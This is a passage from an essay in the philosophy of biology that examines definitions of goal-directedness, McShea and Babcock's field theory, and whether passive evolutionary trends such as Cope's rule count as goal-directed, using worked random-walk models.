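Woodfield's defenders could reply that the tadpole's growth has no goal, and that we only talk as if it did. This is consistent, but they would have to say the same about the kidneys, and probably about most of the examples that made biologists interested in the subject. If they would rather count these examples as goal-directed, they have to say how similar to wanting a process must be to qualify, and it is difficult to see how they could do this without deciding in advance which systems they want to include.

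### Accept the marble, or give up the definition

The first of two ways out is to accept that the marble has a goal. Tugby wonders why we shouldn't call it goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile, and under field theory such cases do count as goal-directed. The difference in degree can't come from *P* and *Q*, since the marble in syrup has perfect scores on both. It has to come from the range of disturbances the system can recover from, which was Nagel's idea of degree. A marble recovers from a push that leaves it inside the bowl, but not from one that knocks it out.

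Once we treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, Nagel's worry that the label is useless becomes much less serious. Nearly everything has a temperature, but the word is still useful because some things are hotter than others.

Bedau's objection about faulty systems is harder to answer. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C has a fault and holds the house at 12 °C. It is persistent and plastic about 12 °C, so if behaviour alone determines the goal, its goal is 12 °C and nothing is wrong with it. We can ask the owner what the thermostat should be doing, but we can't do the same for animals. Ehring described a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its victims instead of killing them. Judged by its behaviour, the bird's goal is to wound, and it always succeeds. So anyone who counts the marble as goal-directed because of its behaviour will find it hard to explain how a system can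 consistently fail.

The other response is to doubt that there is anything to define. Nagel and Mayr assumed that they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and used those processes to test definitions. Okasha doubts that the processes form a natural kind, meaning a group that belongs together in nature, as samples of gold do, and not just in our minds. He gives three reasons: biologists outside neuroscience and psychology rarely use the term "goal-directed", the processes work in very different ways, and people are prone to see purposes where there are none.

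The point about vocabulary is the weakest of these. Nagel had already observed that a statement can attribute a goal without using the word "goal". Mayr's examples include a thrush that migrates "in order to escape the winter", and biologists write sentences like this all the time. But some of these sentences may describe functions rather than goals, so they don't prove that biologists need the idea of a goal.

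The variety of the processes is a more serious problem. Okasha says that understanding one of them tells us nothing about how the others work, but this isn't always true. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that a machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target by more and more on each swing. They noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. This similarity led them to suggest that the cerebellum controls feedback in voluntary movement. A defender can therefore say that at least some goal-directed systems belong together, although this argument doesn't cover the tadpole.

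Our tendency to see purposes everywhere is no reason to doubt that purposes exist, just as seeing faces in clouds is no reason to doubt that faces exist. But it does mean that we can't treat our first impressions as data the way Nagel and Mayr did.

Okasha thinks a defender of natural kinds needs to find something internal that goal-directed systems share, and that the best candidate is a representation of the goal. The representation needn't be conscious. A system could contain a state that represents the goal, compare it with the present situation, and change the situation to reduce the difference. Some animal behaviour works like this. The account would include people, and it would exclude the marble because nothing in the bowl represents the bottom.

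A definition that requires a system to represent its goal would include the tadpole only if the tadpole's genes represent the adult frog, a view that some philosophers have defended but many dispute. The bacterium may be even harder to include. It needs a brief memory of recent concentrations to find food, but it doesn't obviously need to represent where the food is or how much would be enough. A definition strict enough to exclude the marble might therefore exclude the bacterium too.

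## Field theory, or guidance by something larger

Mayr's programs, Woodfield's wants and the representations that Okasha considers are all inside the thing that has the goal. In 2012 Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argued instead that when an animal or machine keeps finding its way to a goal, it is guided by something much larger that surrounds it, such as the sound spreading from a ship or the Earth's magnetic field. He called this larger thing a field, and he and Gunnar Babcock have since developed the idea in a series of papers as "field theory".

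For the homing torpedo, the field is the ship's noise, which fills the water for a long way around. Wherever the torpedo starts or drifts, sound reaches it from the ship's direction, which explains both its persistence and its plasticity. This also removes the puzzle of backward causation, since the sound is already in the water before the torpedo reaches the ship.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, present field theory as a correction to Aristotle. He thought that a hammer gets its purpose from outside, from its maker, whereas an oak has a source of change within itself. But he also believed that some shellfish arise from a warm mixture of earth, water and air, with no parent to pass on a form, which was hard to fit into his scheme. Babcock and McShea argue that guidance always comes from outside, for oaks as well as hammers, and that a craftsman is only one of many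 possible sources.

### What counts as a field

The conditions are easy to meet. A field must be physical, not just a handy way to describe a pattern. It must be larger than the thing it guides and contain it. Its influence must also be non-local, a term from the developmental biologist Michael Levin meaning that what happens at one point depends on conditions at distant points. For example, a bacterium senses only the liquid that touches it, but how much food is dissolved there depends on where the source is. A field can consist of anything that meets these conditions, including light, chemicals, magnetism, and the laws and customs that lead people to pay for a pack of gum at a petrol station.

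A field must also stay stable for longer than the guided thing takes to move or change, so the same structure can be a good field for one animal and a poor one for another. The night sky turns about 15 degrees an hour, so a dung beetle that rolls its ball away for a few minutes can treat the stars as fixed. An Australian Bogong moth migrates over far longer distances. According to *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, the brightest part of the Milky Way can be anywhere from the southeast to almost due west, depending on the season and the hour. A moth that simply flew towards it would often go the wrong way.

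McShea contrasts guidance by a field with a collision between billiard balls. The balls are about the same size, and one affects the other at a single place and moment. If something then nudges the struck ball, the first ball is no longer there to correct its course. McShea calls the influence of one ball on the other "lateral direction" and the influence of a field on something inside it "upper direction". Lateral causes are everywhere, and they include most of the disturbances that a goal-directed system has to recover from.

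A field's effect depends on what is in it. One of McShea's examples is a neon sign outside a roadside restaurant. Drivers who see it may go to the restaurant, a moth flies to the sign itself, and a coyote keeps away from both. Even closely related species can use a field differently. Khaldy, Tocco and colleagues (2021) report in *Compass Cue Integration and Its Relation to the Visual Ecology* that most day-active dung beetles in open country steer mainly by the sun, while those that live among trees and tall grass rely on the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

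Fields can be specific or vague. The ship's noise leads a torpedo to one ship, but a snake's rattle only sends other animals away, in no particular direction. Fields can have gaps, as with a row of buoys that leads boats into a harbour, or the neon sign when a billboard hides it from part of the road. They can be solid, like the sloping bank that returns rainwater to a lake. They can guide not only movement but also changes of state, such as a cell's development into muscle. Field theorists also count some boundaries and the ecology around an evolving species as fields.

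A thing is a field in relation to something smaller. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) always look at three levels: the goal-directed thing, the field around it, and the mechanism inside it that responds to the field. A cell in a growing muscle is part of the mechanism by which the tissue develops, but it is also the field for the molecules inside it.

### The argument from information

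The first of two arguments for the theory concerns what a system needs to know. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A persistent and plastic system adjusts its course according to where it is in relation to its goal.
2. It therefore needs information about which way the goal lies from its present position, wherever that happens to be.
3. The mechanism inside the system does not contain this information. A torpedo's circuits are the same whether the ship is to the north or to the south.
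4. So the information must come from outside the mechanism, and it must be available everywhere the system might go. Only a field fits this description.

Babcock and McShea accept that the mechanism matters, but they claim that it responds to guidance without being the source of it. They compare an old mechanical watch with one that gets its time from a phone. Both contain complicated mechanisms, but when the old watch runs slow, it stays slow until someone resets it. The newer watch corrects itself because it is always within range of a signal.

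McShea accepts the feedback account of the torpedo as engineering, but objects that it puts all the parts of the loop on one level, which hides the fact that the torpedo is inside something much larger. For torpedoes this is mostly a difference of emphasis, since Rosenblueth and colleagues also said that the target's signals guide the torpedo. The difference matters more for the marble, which has no sensor but is in a gravitational field, and for an animal whose goal gives off no signal.

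### The argument from engineering

The second argument asks what it would take to do without a field:

1. A system with no field to guide it would have to carry complete instructions for its movements, fixed in advance.
2. The instructions for one starting point would be wrong for any other, so the system would need a separate set for every trip.
3. On any real trip, something goes slightly wrong.
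4. Fixed instructions take no account of the mistake, so the system carries out every later step from the wrong place.
5. Such a system would therefore be neither plastic nor, after its first error, persistent.

Babcock and McShea illustrate this with a self-driving car that has no satellite signal or road map, only a list of every turn of the steering wheel from one address to another. If one tyre is a little flat, the car will start a turn too early and leave the road. They also imagine a national economy without prices or interest rates, in which each person has lifelong instructions about where to live, what job to do and what to buy. Both systems are possible, but nobody would build one, and Babcock and McShea think natural selection wouldn't produce one.

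This argument is convincing against fixed lists of movements, but its first step leaves out another option. A vehicle can carry a map and track its own motion. Submarines do this with inertial navigation, in which instruments measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer calculates the position from them. USS *Nautilus* had such a system when it passed under the North Pole in 1958. If something pushes the submarine sideways, the instruments register the push and the crew can correct for it without any signal from the destination or a satellite. So persistence is possible without an external guiding signal, at least for a while, but the position estimate slowly drifts and the crew eventually has to check it against something outside.

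### Sea turtles

An adult sea turtle returns to breed on the beach where it hatched, often from hundreds of miles away. It seems to learn the area's magnetic conditions as a hatchling and later use the Earth's magnetic field to find its way back. If a current carries the turtle off course, it can correct its route because the field is present there too.

The turtle is a good case for field theory in one respect, because its beach sends out no signal and the magnetic field would still be there if a storm washed the beach away. A turtle heading for a beach that no longer exists is in the same position as Okasha's salmon, whose home stream has dried up, and field theory can explain what guides the turtle.

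The turtle is a weaker example for the argument from information. If two turtles, one hatched in Florida and the other in Mexico, were side by side in the open sea, they would swim in different directions even though the magnetic field around them was the same. The field tells each turtle where it is, but which beach it heads for depends on something it learned and still carries in its nervous system. McShea is right that the turtle's neural mechanisms are helpless without the field, but the field would be just as useless to a turtle with no memory of home.

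### Dung beetles

A dung beetle cuts a piece from a dung pile, shapes it into a ball and rolls it away in a straight line, because other beetles at the pile may try to steal it. It rolls the ball while walking backwards with its head down.

In 2013, Marie Dacke and colleagues published experiments on how a nocturnal dung beetle rolls its ball in a straight line. Babcock and McShea relate that beetles fitted with small shields blocking their view of the sky became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled straight away from the dung pile. Beetles without shields also lost their way under an overcast sky, so discomfort from the shields alone didn't explain the disorientation. Because the shields hid the whole sky, the researchers used a planetarium to test which part of it the beetles use. The beetles kept their course as well under the Milky Way alone as under a full sky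 of stars. According to *Computer Vision Techniques Demonstrate Robust Orientation Measurement of the Milky Way*, the Milky Way is a useful landmark because it is large and gets brighter from north to south.

According to *The Dung Beetle Dance*, no animal or machine can keep to a straight path without an external reference, because senses and muscles always make small errors. A simple calculation shows how quickly the errors add up. Suppose a beetle without a compass sets out due east and at each step turns by a random angle, typically 10 degrees to one side or the other. Each new error adds to the earlier ones. After *n* steps, its average progress east per step has fallen to

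e<sup>−*nσ*²/2</sup>,

where *σ* is the typical error in radians. Adding up all the steps gives a total of roughly 2/*σ*², which is about 66 steps for an error of 10 degrees. However long the beetle keeps walking, on average it gets no more than 66 steps east of where it started. A beetle that makes errors of the same size but checks the sky before every step starts afresh each time, so 1,000 steps take it about 985 steps east.

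A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung pile uses the sky to tell which way it is facing. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, say that only the light in the sky carries information about where the pile is and which way to go to leave it. That can't be right, because the sky looks the same wherever the pile is. *Varieties of visual navigation in insects* classes the beetle's rolling as "goalless orientation", since the beetle picks a direction at random and has no particular destination. The beetle has to remember which direction it chose, and after a disturbance it can recover by turning until the sky looks as it did before. If someone carried it to the opposite side of the pile and it kept its heading, it would roll its ball straight back into the crowd of beetles there.

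So the third step of the argument from information is too strong. A torpedo can get the direction to the ship from the sound alone, because the sound comes from the ship, but the beetle and the turtle combine something from outside with something they have stored.

### Maps, clocks and switches

Some researchers on insect navigation think that insects steer by internal maps. Babcock and McShea answer that a map wired into a beetle's brain would lead the beetle astray whenever the ground differed from the map. This is a good reason to doubt that a map alone would be enough. The objection is weaker against maps that an animal learns and updates, and it leaves open the possibility that a map helps guide an animal that also looks around.

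Sunflowers raise a similar difficulty. Young plants turn to follow the sun from east to west, and Babcock and McShea point out that they stop doing so in greenhouses where the light source stays in one place. But at night the plants turn back to face east before sunrise, with no sunlight to guide them. They rely on an internal clock set by earlier days of sunlight.

Babcock and McShea discuss one objection of this kind. They imagine an organism that moves towards light when it is young and away from light later in life, because a gene has switched. The gene seems to direct the movement. They answer that there are two goal-directed systems. Light guides the organism's movement, and if the gene's switching is goal-directed too, some larger structure in the body probably guides that. Their answer is consistent, but they concede the main point, because the light is the same at both ages and so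 something inside the organism determines whether it approaches or avoids the light.

A more modest version of the theory is still defensible, namely that nothing stays on course to a goal for long without regular contact with something larger than itself. The evidence supports this much better than the claim that the mechanism provides no guidance.

### Fields inside an embryo

A fertilised egg develops into an animal with its head, limbs and organs in the right places, often even when some cells go astray. The usual explanation is that genes direct this development. If so, the guidance comes from deep inside the system, and field theory is wrong about one of the most impressive goal-directed processes.

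Babcock and McShea reply that genes are in the wrong place to do this. A cell in a developing spine has the same genes as its neighbours, and those genes don't specify where in the spine it is. But the cell can respond to its surroundings. Cells release substances that form gradients across large parts of the embryo, and biologists call these gradients morphogenetic fields. In an early fruit fly embryo, gradients of messenger RNA (the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein) run the length of the body. Differences in concentration guide how the body divides into segments and, eventually, where the head and limbs form. In sea urchins, the cells that will form the skeleton seem to find their places with the help of a field that spans much of the embryo.

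McShea and Babcock claim that guidance is always external, and they include these fields inside the embryo because "external" only has meaning in relation to a particular thing. The gradient is external to the cells it guides but internal to the embryo. McShea and Babcock extend this idea to agency, which they think requires an organism to contain both a field and the parts it guides.

Levin's work on flatworms provides the best evidence that a large structure can hold information that the genes do not. When researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, it could grow a head at each end. When they repeatedly cut off the new heads, two heads kept growing back, although the researchers had not changed the worm's genes.

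Both heads were still flatworm heads. Babcock and McShea accept that genes mainly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat, but they call this mechanism, not guidance. If the goal of development is a bat, it is strange to say that the genes responsible for its being a bat play no part in directing development towards that goal. They also admit that the exact nature of the field is unknown in most cases. Embryonic fields are well established in some animals, but the claim that fields guide the whole of development goes beyond the present evidence.

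### Wants as fields

The alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone is harder to account for. If a field guides him, it can't come from his goal.

Babcock and McShea propose that a person's desire is the field that guides their behavior. They take from David Hume the idea that reasoning never moves anyone to act without a desire. In their example, a person wants to buy bread. The person thinks about car keys, traffic and how many loaves to get, and a friend telephones and talks for 20 minutes. The desire for bread outlasts all of this and keeps bringing the person back to the errand. Desires change more slowly than thoughts, just as larger things change more slowly than the smaller things they contain.

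They mean this literally. They propose that a want is a large pattern in the brain, perhaps of nerve activity, chemicals or electromagnetism, that physically surrounds the smaller systems that produce thoughts and movements. In *Recent Research*, McShea calls the application to human wants speculative. McShea and Babcock say that nothing in neurobiology contradicts it but that it has no positive support. Some common models of voluntary action describe a chain of causes running from one brain area to the next, with nothing nested inside anything else. In their 2021 paper, Babcock and McShea nevertheless suggest that the burden of proof is now on anyone who disagrees, which is a strong demand given that the idea has no direct evidence.

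Even if wants turn out to be fields, the theory must still explain what makes one pattern of brain activity the alchemist's desire for the philosopher's stone and another his neighbour's desire for a loaf of bread. A pattern's size and its position around other brain systems don't explain this. The obvious answer is that each pattern represents the thing wanted, which would mean the theory needs representation after all, at least for goals that exist only in someone's mind.

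Babcock and McShea also argue that wants have outside sources. The smell from a bakery can make a passer-by want bread, and an advertisement can do the same to thousands of readers. This is plausible for bread, but some fears and desires seem to be innate. Babies as young as six months show signs of fear when they see spiders. Babcock and McShea trace this to the morphogenetic fields that shaped the baby's brain and to the surroundings in which its ancestors evolved. This changes the question from what guides the baby's behaviour now to what produced the mechanism that guides it. Those ancestral surroundings are not around the baby today, so they don't meet the theory's requirement that a field be present wherever the guided thing goes.

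### Does the theory include too much?

Under field theory, the marble in the bowl is goal-directed, and so is a rock falling down a well, since gravity directs both of them to the bottom. Babcock and McShea are comfortable with this because they are making an empirical generalisation, that every goal-directed system anyone has looked at closely turns out to consist of a small thing guided by a larger one. They don't define "goal-directed" as being inside a field, or as having persistence and plasticity. The rock is consistent with their generalisation, though it would refute a definition that was meant to exclude it.

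They add that the rock is only minimally goal-directed. One reason is that goal-directed behaviour needs a balance between guidance and freedom, as McShea (2016) argues in *Freedom and purpose in biology*. Something that never wandered would never have to recover. Babcock and McShea (2023) similarly observe in *Resolving teleology’s false dilemma* that a lion that caught every gazelle would not need to try. A rock in a well has almost no freedom to wander and very little chance of failing.

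The other reason is that a beetle has many levels of structure nested inside it, and many systems working side by side, while a rock has none that matter to its fall. This kind of complexity is a less satisfactory measure of goal-directedness. A beetle's hormone regulation adds to its complexity without making it any better at leaving the dung pile. Covering a beetle's head leaves its internal structure unchanged, but the beetle then goes round in circles. The number of levels may indicate how many goals a system can have, or how elaborate they can be, but not how strongly the system tends towards any one of them.

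The more serious worry is that nothing could count against the theory. Almost everything is inside something larger, and the conditions for being a field are so loose that a determined theorist could probably find one for any system. Babcock and McShea test their idea on caribou, which migrate partly to escape mosquitoes. Each mosquito is much smaller than a caribou, and each bite is a local event. But at their summer peak the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh roughly 44,000 tonnes, and they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood from one caribou in a day. Babcock and McShea conclude that the whole mosquito population is a field. It surrounds the herd, and the herd drifts towards places with fewer insects, much as a bacterium drifts along a chemical gradient.

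The description is reasonable, but it shows that an observer who steps back far enough can describe many local events as a field. Babcock and McShea respond that the idea of a mechanism is just as permissive, yet biologists find it useful. They have a point, since "look for the mechanism" is good advice even though no discovery could prove that something lacks one, and "look for the field" might have led researchers to the beetle's use of the night sky sooner. But such advice can only be more or less helpful, unlike a generalisation that evidence could overturn.

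Claims about particular fields are easier to test. If a field guides a system, then removing or shifting the field should change where the system goes without changing its internal mechanism. The results with the covered beetles matched this prediction. An equivalent test for a want would be to find the large pattern of brain activity that supposedly surrounds a person's thoughts about bread, disrupt it, and see whether the person still has those thoughts but no longer goes to the bakery.

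## Passive trends and whether a boundary can direct

Field theory counts some boundaries as fields. If that is right, a group of animals can have a goal just because its members can't be smaller than a certain size. The slow rise in a group's average body size is a good test of this idea.

Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, is the tendency of animal groups to evolve towards larger bodies. The rule has many exceptions. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* lists dinosaurs and North American fossil mammals among the groups that follow it, and insects and certain freshwater fish among those that don't.

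*An Explanation for Cope's Rule* (Stanley, 1973) argues that groups of animals tend to evolve larger bodies because they start out small, not because large animals catch more prey and are harder for predators to kill. Stanley thought that each population evolves towards the size that suits it best, which may be larger or smaller than its present one. He argued that groups start out small because large species need specialised bodies, which make them unlikely ancestors for a new kind of animal. An elephant, for example, has to have thick legs because weight increases faster than the strength of bone as an animal gets bigger. New groups therefore usually descend from small species, and most of the sizes open to them are larger.

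Body size also has a lower limit. In birds and mammals, metabolic rate climbs steeply as body weight falls to about 4 or 5 grams. Stanley found many species just above this size and hardly any below it. (The smallest living mammals, the Etruscan shrew and the bumblebee bat, weigh about 2 grams.) He concluded that Cope's rule describes "evolution from small size rather than toward large size", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large size is a goal.

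Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about complexity in Scientific American in the 1990s. He argued that chemistry and physics made life begin beside a "left wall" of minimum complexity. A few lineages moved away from the wall and became more complex. Many others became simpler, but nobody notices them because simple organisms already existed. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell argue in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* (2020) that animals have become smaller or lost traits at least as often as they have become larger or gained them. Tapeworms, for example, almost certainly have simpler brains than their ancestors.

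### A random walk beside a wall

A simple model shows how an average can rise when nothing pushes it up. Suppose a lineage's size is a whole number that starts at 0, the smallest possible size. At each step it goes up or down by one with equal probability, except at 0, where it can only go up.

After *n* steps, its expected size is approximately

√(2*n*/π),

which is about 8 after 100 steps and about 16 after 400. It takes four times as long to get twice as far.

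This increase comes entirely from steps the lineage takes from the wall at 0. Each of those steps raises its size by one, while the other steps are fair and leave the expected size unchanged. The expected size therefore equals the expected number of steps from 0. On average, the lineage leaves the wall about 8 times in the first 100 steps, and the other 92 or so steps cancel out. Over the next 300 steps, it leaves the wall only about 8 more times, because it has usually wandered too far away to reach it.

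A lineage with no wall that goes up 52 times in 100, like the *E. coli* in the channel, gains an average of 0.04 per step. That makes 4 after 100 steps and 16 after 400. Someone who knew only the average size at the start and after 400 steps couldn't tell the two processes apart.

Average size can rise even without a boundary or a bias towards larger sizes. Stanley noted that large species can change by larger amounts than small ones. If a species weighing 100 grams is equally likely to double or halve its weight, its expected weight is 125 grams. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the logarithm of size, because doubling and halving change it by equal amounts.

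### Telling a wall from a push

In 1994, McShea introduced the now common names for these two kinds of trend. According to *Evolutionary Trends*, he called a trend *driven* if the forces on its lineages mostly act in the same direction, and *passive* if they act in different directions. Even in a passive trend, each species may have grown or shrunk for a specific reason.

One test is whether the smallest species get larger. In a passive trend they stay near the limit while the average and the maximum rise, whereas a push on the whole group should eventually make them larger too. An observer who looks too early might miss a strong push, because the minimum can fall at first. Suppose 100 lineages start at 0 with no lower limit, and at each step each lineage has a 60% chance of moving up by 1 and otherwise moves down by 1. After 100 steps their average is about 20, but the smallest is probably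 about 5 below the starting point. After 400 steps the average is about 80 and the smallest is around 30.

Changes in the minimum and maximum size together show whether a group's whole range shifted upwards or merely spread out. For groups of clams and snails from the Late Cretaceous, *Approaches to Macroevolution* plots the change in each group's smallest size against the change in its largest. The two cases appear in different parts of the graph.

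A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants, using ancestors that were not close to the limit. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that a species that starts near the minimum will very likely have larger or more complex descendants whether the trend is passive or driven. Fossils seldom show which species descended from which, so researchers often compare older and newer members of the same genus instead. Alroy did this with 1,534 species of North American fossil mammals in *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*. New species were on average 9.1% heavier than older ones in the same genus, and eight such increases in a row would double an animal's weight. But the effect was close to zero among small mammals, and the lower size limit never moved. The minimum alone would have suggested a passive trend, even though the larger mammals were driven toward greater size.

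A third test uses the shape of the distribution. In a passive trend, species crowd near the limit, and a long tail of larger ones extends away from it. A subgroup that lives far from the limit should have no such tail. In the model, lineages that start at 60 spread almost evenly in both directions over 400 steps, since only about 3 in 1,000 reach the wall. If the subgroup has the same long tail as the whole group, something other than the limit is probably producing the tail. The test is useless when the whole group has no tail, which can happen if a push moves every lineage at the same rate.

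*Evolutionary Trends* describes how a trend can be passive within each branch of a group but driven in the group as a whole, or the reverse. Stanley's explanation needs a group that started small, and some groups didn't. One example is the cheilostome bryozoans, sea animals that live in colonies of tiny connected units. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism* reports that the units of the earliest known species were larger than the group's average over the next 150 million years.

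Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, objects that McShea's two terms describe causes, when a researcher should first check that the change is larger than sampling error and then that a random walk would be unlikely to produce it. Even if a trend passes both checks, its size measures only how good the evidence for natural selection is, not how strongly selection favoured the trait.

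### Body size in the sea

One of the largest data sets on Cope's rule shows why this caution is necessary. *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) reports body sizes for 17,208 marine animal genera from the past 542 million years. Mean body volume increased 150-fold, which Stanford Bio-X compares to the difference between a sea urchin about 2 inches long and one nearly a foot long. The largest volume increased by a factor of more than 100,000, while the smallest fell by a factor of less than 10.

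Heim and colleagues found that most of the increase in body size came from differences in how much each class of animals diversified. The classes that were already larger early on diversified most. A minimum size that hardly changes and a maximum that rises sharply look like a passive trend, but they found that random drift from a small starting size could not explain the pattern. They also found that selection for larger bodies had not been at work in most lineages.

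The average body size of marine genera can rise without any lineage growing larger, if large genera give rise to more new genera than small ones do. Suppose the sea contains 99 genera with a body volume of 1 millilitre and one with a body volume of 1,000 millilitres. The average is about 11 millilitres. If the large genus gives rise to 99 others of its own size while the small ones stay as they are, the average rises to about 500 millilitres.

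So a lower limit on size explains rather little of the best-known trend among marine animals. This doesn't refute McShea's argument about boundaries, because he claims only that a trend is goal-directed if a physical limit causes it.

### The balloon

McShea set out this argument in 2023. It has five steps:

1. A physical structure can be a field without pulling on a thing at every moment, as long as it makes the thing's path persistent and plastic.
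2. A boundary can do this. Imagine a helium balloon hovering in a room. If someone moves it ten feet to the north, each atom inside ends up, on average, ten feet further north. The atom bounces about and changes direction all the time, but over many collisions the balloon's skin determines roughly where it goes, wherever in the balloon it started.
3. A lower limit on body size is a boundary of this kind if it has physical causes. If birds much smaller than a hummingbird can't survive, selection blocks any further decrease. The limit affects only species close to it.
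4. A passive trend that results from such a limit therefore has a field guiding it, and is goal-directed to some degree.
5. Some limits have no physical cause. The variance of a set of numbers, which measures how far they differ from each other, can't be less than zero. An animal can't have fewer than zero limbs. There is no field in these cases, so trends that result from them are not goal-directed.

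The balloon is a better example than the size limit because its skin surrounds the helium on all sides. The size limit is a wall on one side only, and a skin on only one side of the helium wouldn't carry it anywhere. There may also be an upper limit, since gravity probably restricts the size of land mammals. But adding a second wall to the model makes the average settle halfway between the two, so if the walls give a group a goal, that goal is medium size. Lineages that start near the upper wall get smaller on average.

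McShea's case is strongest if we imagine the limit moving. Suppose the climate changed so that no mammal under 20 grams could survive. The smallest species would have to evolve larger bodies or die out, and the average size would rise. If the limit later fell, some species would eventually evolve smaller bodies. The average would follow the limit, much as helium follows the skin of a balloon when someone moves it.

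### Lineages and averages

The objections from here on draw on the model and on McShea's other work, not on a published critic.

The most obvious problem is that nothing corrects a deviation away from the wall. Suppose a lineage at size 60 drops to 50 by chance. For the next 50 steps it can't reach the wall, and its expected size stays at 50. McShea accepts that in a passive trend no field acts at every body size. But the argument for fields was that guidance has to be available wherever the guided thing goes, so that it can recover.

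A defender can reply that the group recovers even if a lineage doesn't. Suppose that after 300 steps a disaster kills all but the smallest species, and the group regrows from those. Its average size drops from about 14 to 0. A hundred steps after the disaster, the average is 8 instead of the 16 it would have been. After 1,200 steps, it is about 28 instead of 31. The gap keeps shrinking, so the average returns towards its old path. The effect of a disaster that spared only the large species would also fade, but because the average without the disaster would slowly catch up, not because anything shrank.

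This is a good reply, but it assigns the goal to the group, and a group of species may not be enough of a unit to have one. McShea treats such a group as a loose unit because related species are often similar, so they are likely to respond to their surroundings in the same way and change together. That describes a driven trend, but he needs the group to be a unit in a passive trend. His reason does not apply there because, by his own definition, some species in a passive trend grow while others shrink.

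He could point to the helium again. The gas in a balloon moves north as a whole even though its atoms fly in all directions, and a group of species confined by the same limit might be just as much of a unit. That seems fair, but unlike the gas, a group with only a lower limit has nowhere to end up. In the model, the group's average size keeps rising forever, more and more slowly, without approaching any particular value.

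Field theory allows for fields that only repel, such as a snake's rattle, so McShea can say that the group's goal is to be away from the smallest sizes. He would then have to say the same about a drop of ink released at the side of a glass of still water. The glass stops the ink from spreading in one direction, so the ink's average distance from that side increases, as average size does in the model, until the ink nears the other side. McShea already accepts that a ball in a bowl is slightly goal-directed, so he would probably accept that the ink is too. Most people who ask whether evolution has a goal mean something more than this.

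### Limits that come from logic

The distinction between physical and mathematical limits matters to McShea because of another of his theories. In 2010 he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the *zero-force evolutionary law*, according to which the parts of an organism, and the members of a population, tend to become more different from each other when nothing prevents it. Two identical parts can change in many ways, nearly all of which make them less alike. If we measure complexity by the differences among parts, complexity tends to rise without any selection for it.

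Suppose an animal's front and back legs start the same length. At each step the front legs become one unit longer or shorter relative to the back legs, with equal probability. The size of the difference can't fall below zero, so from zero it can only grow, and from any other value it is equally likely to grow or shrink. The size therefore follows the same random walk as before. The expected size of the difference is about 8 units after 100 steps and about 16 after 400.

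The leg difference and the body size in the model have identical statistics, but McShea's argument implies that only one of them is goal-directed. No measurement of the two trends, including one of persistence or plasticity, could show which.

McShea has a strong answer to this. Field theory is about the causes of patterns, and identical patterns can have different causes. A graph of falling temperature may come from a cooling cup of coffee or from a broken thermometer. The limits also differ in practice. A new climate could change the smallest possible body size, and the average would follow. The smallest possible difference between two legs is always zero, so it makes no sense to ask whether the legs would follow a change in it.

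The line is harder to draw in other cases. McShea treats it as a matter of logic that an organism has at least one type of cell. But a lineage that loses its last cell has died out, just like a lineage of birds that became too small to survive. Gould's wall raises a similar problem. He attributed it to chemistry and physics. Even the simplest living cell has many different parts, so a physical limit would stop a lineage from getting simpler long before its parts were all identical. On McShea's view, a rise in complexity would be goal-directed if it started from Gould's wall but not if it started from a mathematical zero.

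The zero-force law also blurs the line between passive and driven trends. Variance depends on the squares of differences. If the difference between the legs is *d*, then after one more step its expected square is

½(*d* + 1)² + ½(*d* − 1)² = *d*² + 1.

The expected square therefore rises by 1 at every step, however far the difference is from zero. The trend is passive when measured by the difference, because all of the increase happens at the wall, but driven when measured by the square. McShea has described it both ways. In 2005 he expected this tendency to act in all lineages and called the trend driven, and in 2023 he used it as an example of a trend that starts from a lower boundary. Neither description is wrong, but the choice between them depends on the scale as well as on what is happening to the legs.

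### Edges as guidance and edges as noise

McShea's argument is also hard to reconcile with the measure of persistence that he and Lee published in 2020. They discuss a bacterium near the edge of a round dish with food in the middle. Even if the bacterium can't detect the food, it will tend to move towards it, because the edge prevents it from going the other way. They treat this as a distortion, and their formula removes it by subtracting *R*, the share of good moves expected by chance.

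If we treat larger size as the goal of the lineage in the model, the formula gives a persistence of 0 everywhere except at the wall. Persistence is undefined there, as it is in the corner of a grid. So a trend that is goal-directed according to McShea's 2023 argument has no measurable persistence by the 2020 method.

The result is different if we count the wall as guidance instead of subtracting its effect. Over 400 steps, the lineage makes about 16 forced moves upwards, and half of the other 384 are also upwards, for a total of about 208 good moves. Its persistence is then 0.04, about the same as that of the *E. coli* in the channel. Persistence falls from 0.08 over 100 steps to 0.02 over 1,600, because the lineage meets the wall less and less often.

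Lee and McShea may be able to avoid this problem, because they say the right correction depends on what the observer wants to study. If a bacterium is attracted to both food and light, someone studying its search for food should subtract the effect of the light, and someone studying its response to light should subtract the effect of the food. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether a size limit guides evolution should not subtract the effect of the limit.

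This makes the two papers consistent, but the measure then can't support the 2023 argument, because an observer has to decide whether the wall is guidance before calculating the score. The score is 0 or 0.04 depending on that decision. The edge of the dish is physical, surrounds the bacterium and stays where it is, so it also meets McShea's conditions for a field. By the 2023 argument, a bacterium with no sense of smell is therefore slightly goal-directed towards the middle of the dish, whether or not there is food there.

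## Natural selection, ratchets and chance

Biology students learn early that evolution has no goal. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* gives the usual version of this claim, which allows for directional trends but only "of a lesser kind". People who insist on the claim mostly want to rule out a few beliefs. One is that living things get steadily more complex and more perfect, an idea that TalkOrigins traces to the social and religious attitudes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe. Others are that God steers evolution, or that organisms contain a force that drives them upwards, such as Henri Bergson's *élan vital*.

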